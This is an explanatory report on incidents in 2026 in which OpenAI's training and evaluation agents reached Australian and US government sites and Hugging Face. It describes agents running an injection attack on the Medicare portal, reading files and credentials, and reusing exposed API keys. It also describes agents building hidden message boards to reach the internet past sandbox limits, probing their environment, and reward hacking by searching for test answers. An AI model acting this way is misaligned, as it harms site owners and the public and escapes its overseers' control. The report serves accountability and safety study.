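# OpenAI agents' unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites in 2026

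## Why OpenAI's agents were on the open internet

In June 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) agents that the US company OpenAI was using in training and tests reached Australian government websites in ways the company had not authorised. In the most serious case, on 19 June, an agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved non-public data, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Services Australia, the federal agency that runs Medicare payments, uses that portal to publish aggregate figures on the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Its agents also reached at least three other Australian government sites. In the United States, OpenAI's agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau,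 and agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). It has not been established that any of them reached non-public data on a US government site. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the affair public two weeks later. The company apologised on 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

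### Agents and the runs they work in

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or code, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked about Australian spending on a medical service might run a search, open a page, find that it lacks figures for the right year, try another site, download a spreadsheet and write a short program to add up a column. The model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, such as requests to websites, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. Agents usually take these steps without a person approving each one.

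The agents were working in training and evaluation runs, not for customers. These runs are automated sessions in which a model practises tasks or is tested on them. In reinforcement learning, a training method, the model attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An evaluation can use the same kind of task and the same tools, but its score is used only to measure the model. When OpenAI later searched its records for problems, the search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", Information Age reported. People cannot follow that many runs as they happen, so any monitoring has to be done by software.

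A task about health spending leads to government statistics sites because governments publish the figures. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the Medicare portal exists to give researchers, journalists and anyone else downloadable data without a login. A student with the same assignment would probably have ended up there too, but the agent's behaviour does need explaining. According to Information Age, it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the federal health statistics body, before it moved on to the Medicare portal.

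OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's August account of a different intrusion, gives the best available explanation of why an agent with a desk-research task would go beyond what a site offers to the public. It describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its trainers did not intend. In an old example, a boat-racing program learned to circle and collect the same targets without finishing the course. Most cases today are shortcuts like finding the answers on a public website. During one training run, though, OpenAI saw a rise in more worrying behaviour, with agents searching for hidden files, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of their tools. The training process then reinforced that behaviour. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some turned to riskier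 methods the longer they worked.

Those findings come from an investigation of hacking tests and the training behind them, so they apply to a health-spending task only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because an agent that fails at one statistics agency and then forces its way into the next one's server is behaving much as OpenAI describes.

### Live access, stored copies and sandboxes

The agent would not have reached the Australian websites if it had been reading cached pages, which are copies that someone saved earlier. Requests for cached pages go no further than the computer holding the copies, so an agent cannot use them to break into the original site. With live internet access, an agent's requests go to the real website, and the site's server has to process them.

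A developer might prefer the live web to cached pages because cached pages go out of date and cover only what someone thought to save. Caching works especially badly for a statistics portal, because the server builds each table on request from the service and period a visitor chooses, and nobody can store every table in advance. An agent meant to learn research therefore gets better practice on the live web. Building tables on request also makes these portals risky to practise on, because they act on input from strangers.

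In its August account, OpenAI says it disabled internet access "for some tasks", which implies that other tasks kept it. OpenAI says in an apology quoted in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) that it has since blocked live access in "these research environments" and now serves web content from a cache. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) describes this change as a switch to a stored version of the web. OpenAI would have had little to block if the June runs had been offline. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". This complaint is about what the agents did on the sites, and being online does not itself seem to have been the violation.

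OpenAI's set-up most likely allowed the agents onto the open internet. This is an inference, and one reason for caution is that in other OpenAI runs, agents without permitted internet access had gained it on their own by late May, several weeks before the Medicare run.

OpenAI used sandboxes to limit what its agents could reach. These are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model asks for, such as editing a slide deck or running a program, and restrict which code can run and whether its effects can spread. If an agent deletes every file in its sandbox, OpenAI throws the sandbox away and starts another. But a sandbox with permitted web access does much less to protect outside websites from the agent's requests than it does to protect OpenAI's own machines.

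Agents sometimes have internet access by mistake. OpenAI has described a separate case in which an outside firm, Irregular, was testing OpenAI's models on a simulated hacking exercise. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the public internet, so the model did not need to escape from it. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

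### Why the usual safeguards were missing

Information Age describes the Medicare agent as an internal one, without the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI's released products have safeguards such as standing instructions to the model, classifiers that detect dangerous activity, and other models that review an agent's actions. The company uses internal models only in its own research, and in mid-2026 much of that research lacked these safeguards.

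OpenAI deliberately removed some safeguards, because a company that wants to know the worst its model could do in a hacker's hands has to test it without them. In its first public statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the classifiers that normally block such tasks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also notes that safety training takes place during development, so a model still in development may not have finished it.

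The Medicare run's task was to research medical spending, so the need to measure hacking ability cannot explain it. Unfinished safety training might explain it, or OpenAI may simply have omitted protections. The company admits in its August account that it had not extended the protections on its public products to all internal evaluations. It had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

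OpenAI's own later tests suggest that the omission mattered. When OpenAI reran the hacking evaluation with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both results concern a hacking test, so the factor of 100 does not necessarily apply to a statistics task. But they suggest that the model's abilities were only part of the problem, and that the same model would have been far less likely to attack anything if it had run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

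### What counts as a breach

A breach here means getting past a technical control or reaching non-public data without permission. Headlines have used the word for nearly everything the agents did, which makes the affair sound larger and more uniform than the evidence supports. The Medicare case meets the definition. Probing means aggressive or unintended requests to a site that are not shown to have reached non-public data. The attempt on the Department of Education site was an attack that failed. The SEC case is less serious still, because the agents copied public material, although Smalley and Greig report that the agents' trainers had not authorised it.

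The Medicare breach was an injection attack, which means sending a website input that its server wrongly treats as instructions. A café would have the same weakness if its cashier copied whatever customers wrote in the space for their name onto the kitchen ticket, and the kitchen made everything on the ticket. A customer could write "Sam, plus a free slice of cake" and get the cake, because the kitchen would treat part of the name as an order.

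A website has the same weakness if its server fails to separate what visitors type from the commands it runs. OpenAI described the Medicare flaw to Services Australia in roughly these terms: the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. An agent can therefore break into a site that is open to the public.

### The Hugging Face incident

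The Medicare run might never have come to light without a larger intrusion three weeks later. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test.

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of those runs it had switched off both internet access and communication between agents, but the sandboxes could still reach an internal service for installing software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. The service had its own internet connection, and by 26 May an agent had found a way to send requests to the outside world through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the response did not learn how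 significant it was. The Medicare run of 19 June took place during this period. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board and found another way to reach the internet.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that got stuck searched for the solutions online and decided that Hugging Face might have them. On 10 July one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Over the next days the agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and take a limited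 amount of private data. Some agents noted in their reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, and a few others refused to take part. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed that the grader would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, made it public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to the company's internal networks. Its investigators linked its agents to the attack the next day, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed on 30 July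 that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. This happened in test environments run by a partner, after a misunderstanding about whether they had internet access.

By late July, OpenAI was searching its past training and evaluation runs for harm to outside organisations. It said then that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, but that it had found a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. In August, the review found the Medicare run.

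## June 2026: what the agents did on four Australian government sites

OpenAI's review found agent activity on four Australian government sites: the Medicare portal, the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a crime-mapping tool run by the New South Wales (NSW) Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, and a health reporting system in Victoria. An agent broke into the Medicare portal. At the AIHW, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. The NSW and Victorian cases are harder to classify because the agents used credentials that outsiders could obtain, and it is unclear how much of the information they reached was meant to be public.

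### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), which reproduces much of the company's apology of 28 September. The question came from a collection on many subjects, written to resemble the detailed questions users might ask. OpenAI uses these questions to train models to find and interpret public information, and expects them to answer from published statistics.

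This question is harder to answer than it looks because it requires the cost of the relevant medicines, broken down by where the patients live, and the population of each place. Some medicines also treat several conditions, so spending on a particular cream or tablet can include spending on conditions other than skin disease. A government site can publish a lot of data about medicines without providing all the figures needed. OpenAI said that the model "had difficulty obtaining that information" and then took actions the company had not authorised.

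After its attempt at the AIHW failed, the agent moved on to the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 am on Friday 19 June in eastern Australia, according to Information Age. The publication's timeline draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Albanese dated the same breach to 18 June. It was still late morning on Thursday 18 June in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

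Albanese described a similar sequence to reporters in New York. According to the official transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent met "repeated blocks" and looked for other ways to get the information. "Didn't accept no for an answer, if you like," he said. He did not mention the AIHW or identify the sites that had blocked the agent. Some of the blocks were probably the AIHW's, since the public side of the Medicare portal has no login that could have refused the agent. The portal could still have rejected requests or returned errors, so some of the blocks may have come from it too.

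The agent got in with an injection attack. It sent instructions through the public reporting page, and the server carried them out without requiring an account or password. A program that runs an outsider's instructions usually does so with its own permissions, so the outsider can read anything the program can, including files that the public page never displays. OpenAI described the flaw, and Services Australia's security staff confirmed on 15 September that it existed.

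OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September has the most specific list of what the agent did once it was inside:

- It read portions of the portal's internal program files and settings.
- It obtained a list of files.
- It created a small test file on the server and read it back.

OpenAI did not explain the test file. The agent was probably checking whether it could change things on the server as well as read them, since writing a file and reading it back is an ordinary way to test this. Someone who can write to a statistics server may be able to alter the figures it publishes or leave a program behind.

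In the same email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had deleted data, set up a way to get back in later, or accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI later changed its account of the credentials.

According to the apology, the agent also reviewed technical information about the system and its source code, the text of the programs that run it. OpenAI says the agent did all this while still looking for the spending figure. That explanation suits the company and rests on its reading of its own records, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Source code can show where a program keeps its data, which would help an agent looking for a breakdown that wasn't on the public page. A journalist in New York asked Albanese whether a foreign state or someone else was behind the intrusion. By OpenAI's account, it began with an ordinary research question.

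It is less clear whether the agent was in training or under test. *'Extreme concern'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster ABC News, quotes a spokesperson as saying in September that the activity took place "during an internal evaluation". In its apology four days later, OpenAI referred to "internal training and evaluation". The difference matters because, if this was a training run, a good score earned using what the agent found on the server would have made similar behaviour a little more likely in later runs.

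### Conflicting accounts of what the agent took

OpenAI described the breach three times in September, and the descriptions do not match. On 10 September it privately emailed Services Australia and acknowledged that the agent had read parts of program files and settings. On 24 September, after Albanese had gone public, its spokesperson said that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". This was milder than the email. The word "included" keeps the statement from being false, but a reader would have thought that the agent had seen only the names of internal files, not their contents. On 28 September OpenAI gave its fullest account, saying that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and written files.

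The most serious discrepancy concerns credentials, such as passwords or access keys, which systems accept as proof of identity. Credentials taken from one server may give access to other systems. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had no evidence the agent had accessed any, but 18 days later it told the public that the agent had retrieved some. iTnews, in *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, suggested that this might explain the government's alarm. The later account is more credible because OpenAI had had more time to investigate, and a company apologising for a breach has no reason to make it sound worse than it was.

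The two versions may describe the same material. Programs often keep their database passwords in their settings, and OpenAI had reported from the start that the agent read settings. If the credentials were there, OpenAI probably missed them in its first review. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain what the credentials were for.

OpenAI admitted only that its agents had retrieved credentials, not that they had used them. Albanese had said that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of Services Australia's network, but he said this several days before OpenAI's public admission, while a forensic investigation was still under way.

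The accounts also differ, less seriously, on what the agent wrote. OpenAI's email mentioned one small test file. Albanese, citing advice from Services Australia, spoke of the agent "writing files" to the internal server and said investigators were looking into it further. OpenAI then also used the plural in its apology. Both sides now accept that the agent wrote files to the server, but their statements identify only the test file. Services Australia could have found the files on its own server or repeated what OpenAI had told it, so it is uncertain whether the two accounts are independent on this point.

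All the accounts agree that there is no sign the agent reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI bases this on its review of the run, but the change over credentials suggests that the review could be wrong. A better reason for confidence is that the portal, as Albanese described it, is a public-facing statistics site with non-sensitive information on matters such as spending, so one would not expect it to hold patient files. Even so, he said only that no personal information was "believed" to have been accessed "at this stage".

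In the press, Smalley and Greig described the portal as "containing private information". That is accurate if "private" means non-public, since the agent read internal files. Most readers will take it to mean personal details, but Albanese's statement and OpenAI's email both contradict that reading. Smalley and Greig also reported that the agents did not access individuals' medical records.

Other outlets made the target sound bigger than it was. Hollingworth (2026) wrote in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that an agent had hacked Medicare, the public insurance scheme. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) names the wrong agency, since Services Australia runs the portal. Medicare pays for the health care of most people in Australia, and a break-in to its payment or claims systems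 would have been much more serious than a break-in to the server that publishes its totals.

The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, instead understated the breach. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he told reporters on 24 September that the impact was "relatively minor", that the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics, and that the system had "not been in any way compromised". He left out the internal files, which Albanese had already mentioned. His last claim is wrong if he meant the portal, because a server that has run an outsider's commands and stored an outsider's files has been compromised in the ordinary sense. He may have meant Medicare as a whole, in which case his claim was much the same as Albanese's.

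### The other three sites

Marles also disputed that the agents had breached four government sites. He said they had accessed public information in the normal way at the AIHW, Victoria's health department and the NSW crime statistics bureau, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). On the same day, Hollingworth's headline described three other government systems as "potentially compromised".

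Neither description fits well with the details OpenAI published four days later. Those details are the main evidence for all three cases, and they come from the company rather than the agencies concerned. Marles, a federal minister, was speaking about two state government sites.

OpenAI's own distinction between the cases also counts against Marles. Smalley and Greig report that the company said the AIHW incident did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI gave that reason only for the AIHW incident, which implies that it thought the NSW and Victorian incidents went further.

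#### NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research

The bureau's Crime Mapping Tool lets anyone look up the state's crime figures on a map. An OpenAI model used it to research public crime statistics. That is a different subject from skin medicines, so the activity on the four sites almost certainly came from more than one task.

An interactive map of this kind loads in the visitor's browser, then requests figures from the bureau's server through an application programming interface (API), a channel programs use to exchange data. Each request is meant to include a credential, which the tool supplies to the browser automatically. The model used the API to request both data and metadata, which is information about the website itself. Gibson reports that the system returned application configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata. OpenAI says the model did not access individuals'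 crime records.

OpenAI describes no control that the model got past in the NSW case, and the credentials came from the public tool. The bureau may not have noticed that they also gave access to logs of a system's internal jobs. But the model could probably tell that the logs were not meant for the public, since they are not crime statistics and it is hard to see why the bureau would have wanted to publish them.

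Whether this was a breach therefore depends on whether the bureau meant to keep the material private. If it did, the model accessed non-public data without permission, even though the server returned it on request. Marles's description of normal access to public information fits the map and the statistics, but not the logs and configuration.

#### Victorian Department of Health

In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key, which works like a password for software. They used it to query the reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information, which OpenAI lists under the state's health department. The agents retrieved aggregate survey statistics and the system's configuration. OpenAI says the agents did not access medical records or survey responses that could be traced to a person.

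OpenAI says it is unclear to what extent the public should have been able to see this information, and that the answer depends on the agency's access policies. That uncertainty is reasonable, because a key can be exposed deliberately or by mistake. Some public websites, including the NSW tool, deliberately include a key that lets visitors' browsers fetch published figures. An agent that uses such a key to fetch those figures is doing the same thing as the page. In other cases, a developer leaves a key in view by mistake. Finding that key doesn't give an agent permission to use it, and using it would count as a breach even if the agent took nothing of value.

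The second possibility is worth taking seriously because OpenAI's agents also used exposed credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion and in a small number of other cases. Evidently some agents would use a key because it worked, without confirming that they had permission. This does not establish what kind of key they found in Victoria, but the agency could clarify that by explaining what the key was for.

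OpenAI has described the data in the Victorian incident as survey statistics. It did not link the incident to the Medicare run in its apology, although the agent in that run was looking for figures about Victorian communities.

#### Australian Institute of Health and Welfare

In the AIHW case, the agents did ordinary research but also tried, and failed, to go further. They collected aggregate statistics from the institute's website and other sources, using third-party services that fetch web pages or files on a user's behalf. Like many human researchers, they also requested the data behind charts directly instead of reading the numbers off the picture. OpenAI says the material appears to have been publicly available, and reports no compromise of the institute's systems and no access to individual medical records.

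When an agent uses a go-between, the website receives the request from the service that fetches the page and may be unable to tell who asked for it. The AIHW could therefore have had difficulty recognising this traffic as OpenAI's, although OpenAI has not suggested that the agents used the services to hide.

Separately, agents tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls. These attempts probably include the one before the Medicare breach, since Information Age also describes an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data. If so, OpenAI judged the first stage of its most serious incident in Australia too minor to disclose.

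OpenAI's criterion was evidently what the agents obtained. That approach has some merit. Public websites receive failed intrusion attempts all the time, from automated scanners as well as people, and a company that reported every rejected request would bury the few reports that need urgent action. The AIHW also had no stolen data to trace, no patients to warn and no known vulnerability to fix.

But "consistent with public access" describes the statistics the agents downloaded much better than it describes their attempts to get past the controls, which members of the public do not normally make. The agents stayed within what was public because the controls held, so under a criterion based on results, OpenAI gets credit for the AIHW's security. The institute also doesn't learn things it might want to know, such as which controls the agents had tested and whether similar agents were likely to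 come back. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses, in which nobody is hurt, for much the same reason.

On 19 June, an agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and shortly afterwards took non-public data from another. This strengthens the case for reporting failed attempts, because knowing about the first attempt would have helped anyone trying to protect the second site. OpenAI included the AIHW in its apology, so the public did eventually learn of the incident.

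### A later case in New South Wales

Another site came to light after the original four. iTnews reported in *NSW National Parks web app accessed by OpenAI agent* that the incident had been classified as a "misalignment", meaning that an AI system acted against its developer's intentions. Geelan (2026) probably covers the same case in *Another AI hack as Altman's OpenAI steals NSW government data*, published on 3 October. The article describes an agent accessing public information on a NSW government web application, which does not fit the headline's "hack" and "steals". On this evidence, the case was an unwanted use of public pages, and the Medicare portal remains the only confirmed break-in.

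### The four sites compared

| Site | What the agents did | Data reached | Control bypassed | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Ran commands on the server, read internal files and settings, wrote files | Internal program files, source code, credentials, aggregate statistics | Yes. The server carried out instructions sent through its public reporting page | OpenAI and Albanese. Services Australia confirmed the flaw |
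| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent data and metadata requests through the public Crime Mapping Tool | Application configuration, operational jobs and logs, website metadata | None known. The tool supplies the credentials | OpenAI. Marles called it normal access to public information |
| Victorian Department of Health | Queried a reporting system with an exposed access key | Reporting configuration, aggregate survey statistics | Unclear. It depends on the health information agency's access policies | OpenAI. Marles called it normal access to public information |
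| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics, queried chart data, tried to bypass access controls | Aggregate statistics, apparently all public | No. The attempts failed | OpenAI. Information Age also reports a failed attempt. Marles called it normal access to public information |

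## What the agents did on US government websites

There is no confirmed case of OpenAI's agents reaching non-public data on a US government site. Besides the incidents at the SEC, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education, outside researchers found aggressive activity on the sites of many other federal and state bodies, though some of it may have been unrelated to OpenAI.

The Census Bureau case is the hardest to classify because the agents used login credentials they had found online, but the government says the data they collected was already public.

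### Securities and Exchange Commission

OpenAI disclosed the SEC and Census activity on Friday 25 September, a day after Albanese made the Medicare breach public. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the agents had visited SEC.gov, where the financial markets regulator publishes companies' filings, and Investor.gov, its advice site for ordinary investors. Huamani and Burke report that OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to the SEC's data or systems, and no evidence of a compromise or vulnerability.

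That list covers everything that made the Medicare case serious, but it rests on OpenAI's reading of its own records. Three days later, the company had to revise a similar assurance it had given about credentials on the Medicare portal. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, report that the agencies also say the agents exposed no private data.

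The agents posted publicly available SEC data on an internet forum, according to Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. This is the most likely reason OpenAI called the activity unexpected, since reading a public website isn't misconduct.

It is unclear why an agent would do this, but agents elsewhere used public pages to help each other. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Others left links on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. An agent that had found a figure in an SEC filing may have posted it for other agents with the same task. If so, the forum's owner has more reason to object than the SEC,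 because the SEC had already published the data.

Elliott and Huo write that the agents gained access to SEC and Commerce Department websites "in unauthorized ways". The phrase is accurate if it means that OpenAI had not authorised this behaviour. But nobody needs special permission to read SEC.gov, and a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the agents had got into a closed part of the site.

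OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company's review had mostly found "routine research tasks", and that its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. That fairly describes reading company filings, but not the agents' use of other people's credentials at the Census Bureau.

### Census Bureau

The agents downloaded Census Bureau data using login details they had found online, according to Raw Story. *Former Biden official* (Castillo, 2026) adds that the login details reportedly came from public code repositories, where programmers share their work. *ChatGPT Goes Rogue* (Williams, 2026) mentions only "developer-oriented tools".

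These descriptions probably all refer to an API key, an access key that a program sends with each request so that the server can identify whose program sent it. Someone who writes a program to download census tables may leave their key in the code and expose it if they publish the code.

An API key gives only the access its issuer has attached to it. A bank's key might let a program move money, while the Census Bureau's keys give access to its public statistics and are free to people who register with an email address. Someone who uses another person's Census Bureau key can get only the data they could have got with their own. But the Bureau no longer knows who is making the requests, and the key's owner may find their allowance used up or be blamed for what the other person did.

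If the agents used keys like these, they got only what they could have had by signing up. Perhaps they had no email address to sign up with, or someone else's key was quicker to find. This explanation fits what both sides have said about the data. Castillo reports that the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, says the data was already public. Williams reports that OpenAI told the BBC the same about all the government information its agents had accessed.

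There is still less evidence about the Census Bureau than about the SEC. In Huamani and Burke's account, OpenAI's list of things it did not find covers only the SEC. It is also unclear whose credentials the agents used at the Census Bureau, and whether those credentials could have given access to anything besides public tables.

Castillo, a former assistant secretary in the Commerce Department, accepts that nobody has called the incident a breach. But she fears that a more capable agent could combine census data with property records, voter files and commercial data to learn what the Census Bureau meant to hide. The bureau publishes totals, and federal law keeps individual answers confidential for 72 years. After 2010, the bureau concluded that someone could work backwards from its published data to records about real people. Each table of totals rules out some combinations of residents,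 and enough tables together can leave very few. The bureau overhauled its privacy protections in response.

That may be a real risk, but it has little to do with the borrowed credentials. Other people can download the same tables, and there is no sign that the agents tried to identify anyone. The article's headline, in which AI is "already collecting your Census data", makes it sound as though agents had obtained people's census answers.

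### The FBI's crime statistics

Agents apparently built by OpenAI did much the same on an FBI crime-statistics site. Nolan reported this on 9 September, more than two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure about the SEC and the Census Bureau. Kenneth DeGraff, an independent researcher, found that agents had searched the open web for exposed API keys and reused them to pull data from the site. One of the keys was on an obscure page of GitHub, a code-sharing site.

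The researchers said that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database and had only got around restrictions on automated visitors. "Almost anyone could acquire these API keys," they added. This suggests another reason for an agent to collect keys, which is that each extra key allows more requests if a site limits the number per key.

The agents may have made at least one person's exposure worse. Nolan reports that they sent tens of thousands of requests to a single Vanderbilt University news page, writing their FBI queries and one user's key into a public log.

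The FBI data was harmless, but the same habit of using exposed credentials helped agents reach private data in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Department of Education

The most serious known attempt on a US government site was on 17 June, less than two days before the Medicare breach. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents sent more than 200,000 requests that day to the Civil Rights Data Collection, a Department of Education site that publishes statistics on schools. One type of request was a basic injection attempt, which failed. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published these findings on 30 September.

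The agents were probably trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems find obscure facts online. The question, which does not call for hacking, is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in the 2017–18 school year. Codes in the agents' requests match that school year, the bullying figures and the four states.

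The agents made two hundred thousand requests for a question that needs about eight numbers, two for each state. The total was high partly because the site identifies school years and types of data by code numbers, and the agents often tried the codes in order until they found the right ones. Many agents were probably also working on the same question at once, since developers often run a task many times in training and testing. The agents sent the requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand, which is how the researchers came to see the requests.

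In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, the agents tried a negative number, a blank and a pair of states where the site expects the code for one state. Then they added text to a state's code that would have made a badly built server ignore the filter and return data for every state. This technique is called SQL injection, after the language many programs use to query databases.

The odd values could have an innocent explanation. An agent comparing four states might reasonably try to request several at once, or look for a code that covers the whole country. But someone looking for a weakness would also send unexpected values to see how the server handled them. Cable and colleagues say the purpose is unclear without the agents' written reasoning. The injection attempt is much harder to explain as innocent, because a normal request would not contain the added text.

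If the attempt had worked, the agents would probably have gained little immediately, because the figures for all the states came from a table that the site already publishes. But they would also have learned that they could make the server run their instructions. On the Medicare portal, an agent that had found a similar weakness went on to read internal files and write its own. Differences between the two servers may explain the different outcomes better than differences between the agents.

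Cable and colleagues' evidence suggests that the agents were searching for published school statistics. Raw Story describes them as searching for records from the department's civil rights office, which might be taken to mean complaints from students or parents. The department said it had found no sign of any effect on its website or databases.

OpenAI has accepted responsibility for the SEC and Census activity, but not for this incident. In September it said it was still investigating. The agents appear to be OpenAI's, partly because more than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai".

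Cable and colleagues also found a similar failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 requests related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911 contained attack text, but they do not confidently attribute it to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) applies the same caution to the Education Department incident, but the original report does not.

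#### Did the agents obtain Education Department keys?

NBC News reportedly said that the agents had obtained developer API keys from the Education Department and redistributed SEC data. The New York Times also reported that agents posted SEC data on a forum, but there is little support for the claim about the keys.

Raw Story and Castillo instead say that the agents used the credentials to get Census data, and Williams also connects the developer tools with the Census Bureau. Greenbaum (2026), in *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites*, links to the story on NBC News's site but describes the Education Department incident only as an attempted hack. The Education Department requests that Cable and colleagues published contain no API key, so the department's site seems to have answered requests without one. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that someone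 confused the Education Department with the Census Bureau.

Agents may have picked up a key to some other Education Department service, but such a key would not necessarily have given access to anything private. For example, the department's College Scorecard publishes data on the costs and results of US colleges, and programmers can get a key to it by registering.

### Other federal and state sites

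Cable and colleagues found that agents had also probed websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the SEC. They found similar activity on the sites of state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. They describe the tactics as aggressive but short of hacking. The agents often used the sites in ways the site owners did not intend, and sometimes broke explicit usage policies.

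A usage policy sets rules for visitors, such as a limit on how fast a program may request pages. An agent that ignores the limit can slow the site down for everyone else, which would give the owner good reason to block it. But an agent can break such a rule without getting past a technical control, and requesting a page from a public White House website doesn't help it reach the White House's internal files.

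Some of this activity may be part of the incidents already described, since the Census Bureau is part of the Commerce Department and the FBI is part of the Justice Department. Some may also have come from other developers' agents. Huamani and Burke quote Transluce as saying that part of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". In the blog post *OpenAI's AI agents reached the Census Bureau, SEC and Education Department*, Mark (2026) puts the activity on Navy, Justice Department and CDC sites in that category.

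Cable and colleagues have so far found no case of agents getting information that was not already public. Their data comes from Arquivo.pt and urlquery.net, two outside services that agents used to send requests, so it does not include requests that agents sent directly to government servers. The finding is therefore good evidence about the traffic the researchers saw but much weaker evidence about the agents' other activity. OpenAI's records and the agencies' server logs could provide the missing data.

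### Whether any US site was breached

On the available evidence, no US government site had a breach comparable to the Medicare one. The SEC incident involved public data, and the attack on the Education Department failed.

The Census and FBI cases are less clear-cut, because requiring a key is a technical control of sorts, and the agents used other people's keys. But when almost anyone can get a key, the requirement mainly limits how heavily each person uses the service and hardly restricts who can see the data. "Using credentials without permission to collect public data" is a more accurate description than "breach", which would put these cases in the same category as running commands on the Medicare server. The description would have to change for the Census Bureau if the credentials turned out to have given access to something that ordinary users cannot see.

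Raw Story reports that OpenAI says none of the US incidents was a breach. The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, but the agencies' statements and Transluce's findings are consistent with it.

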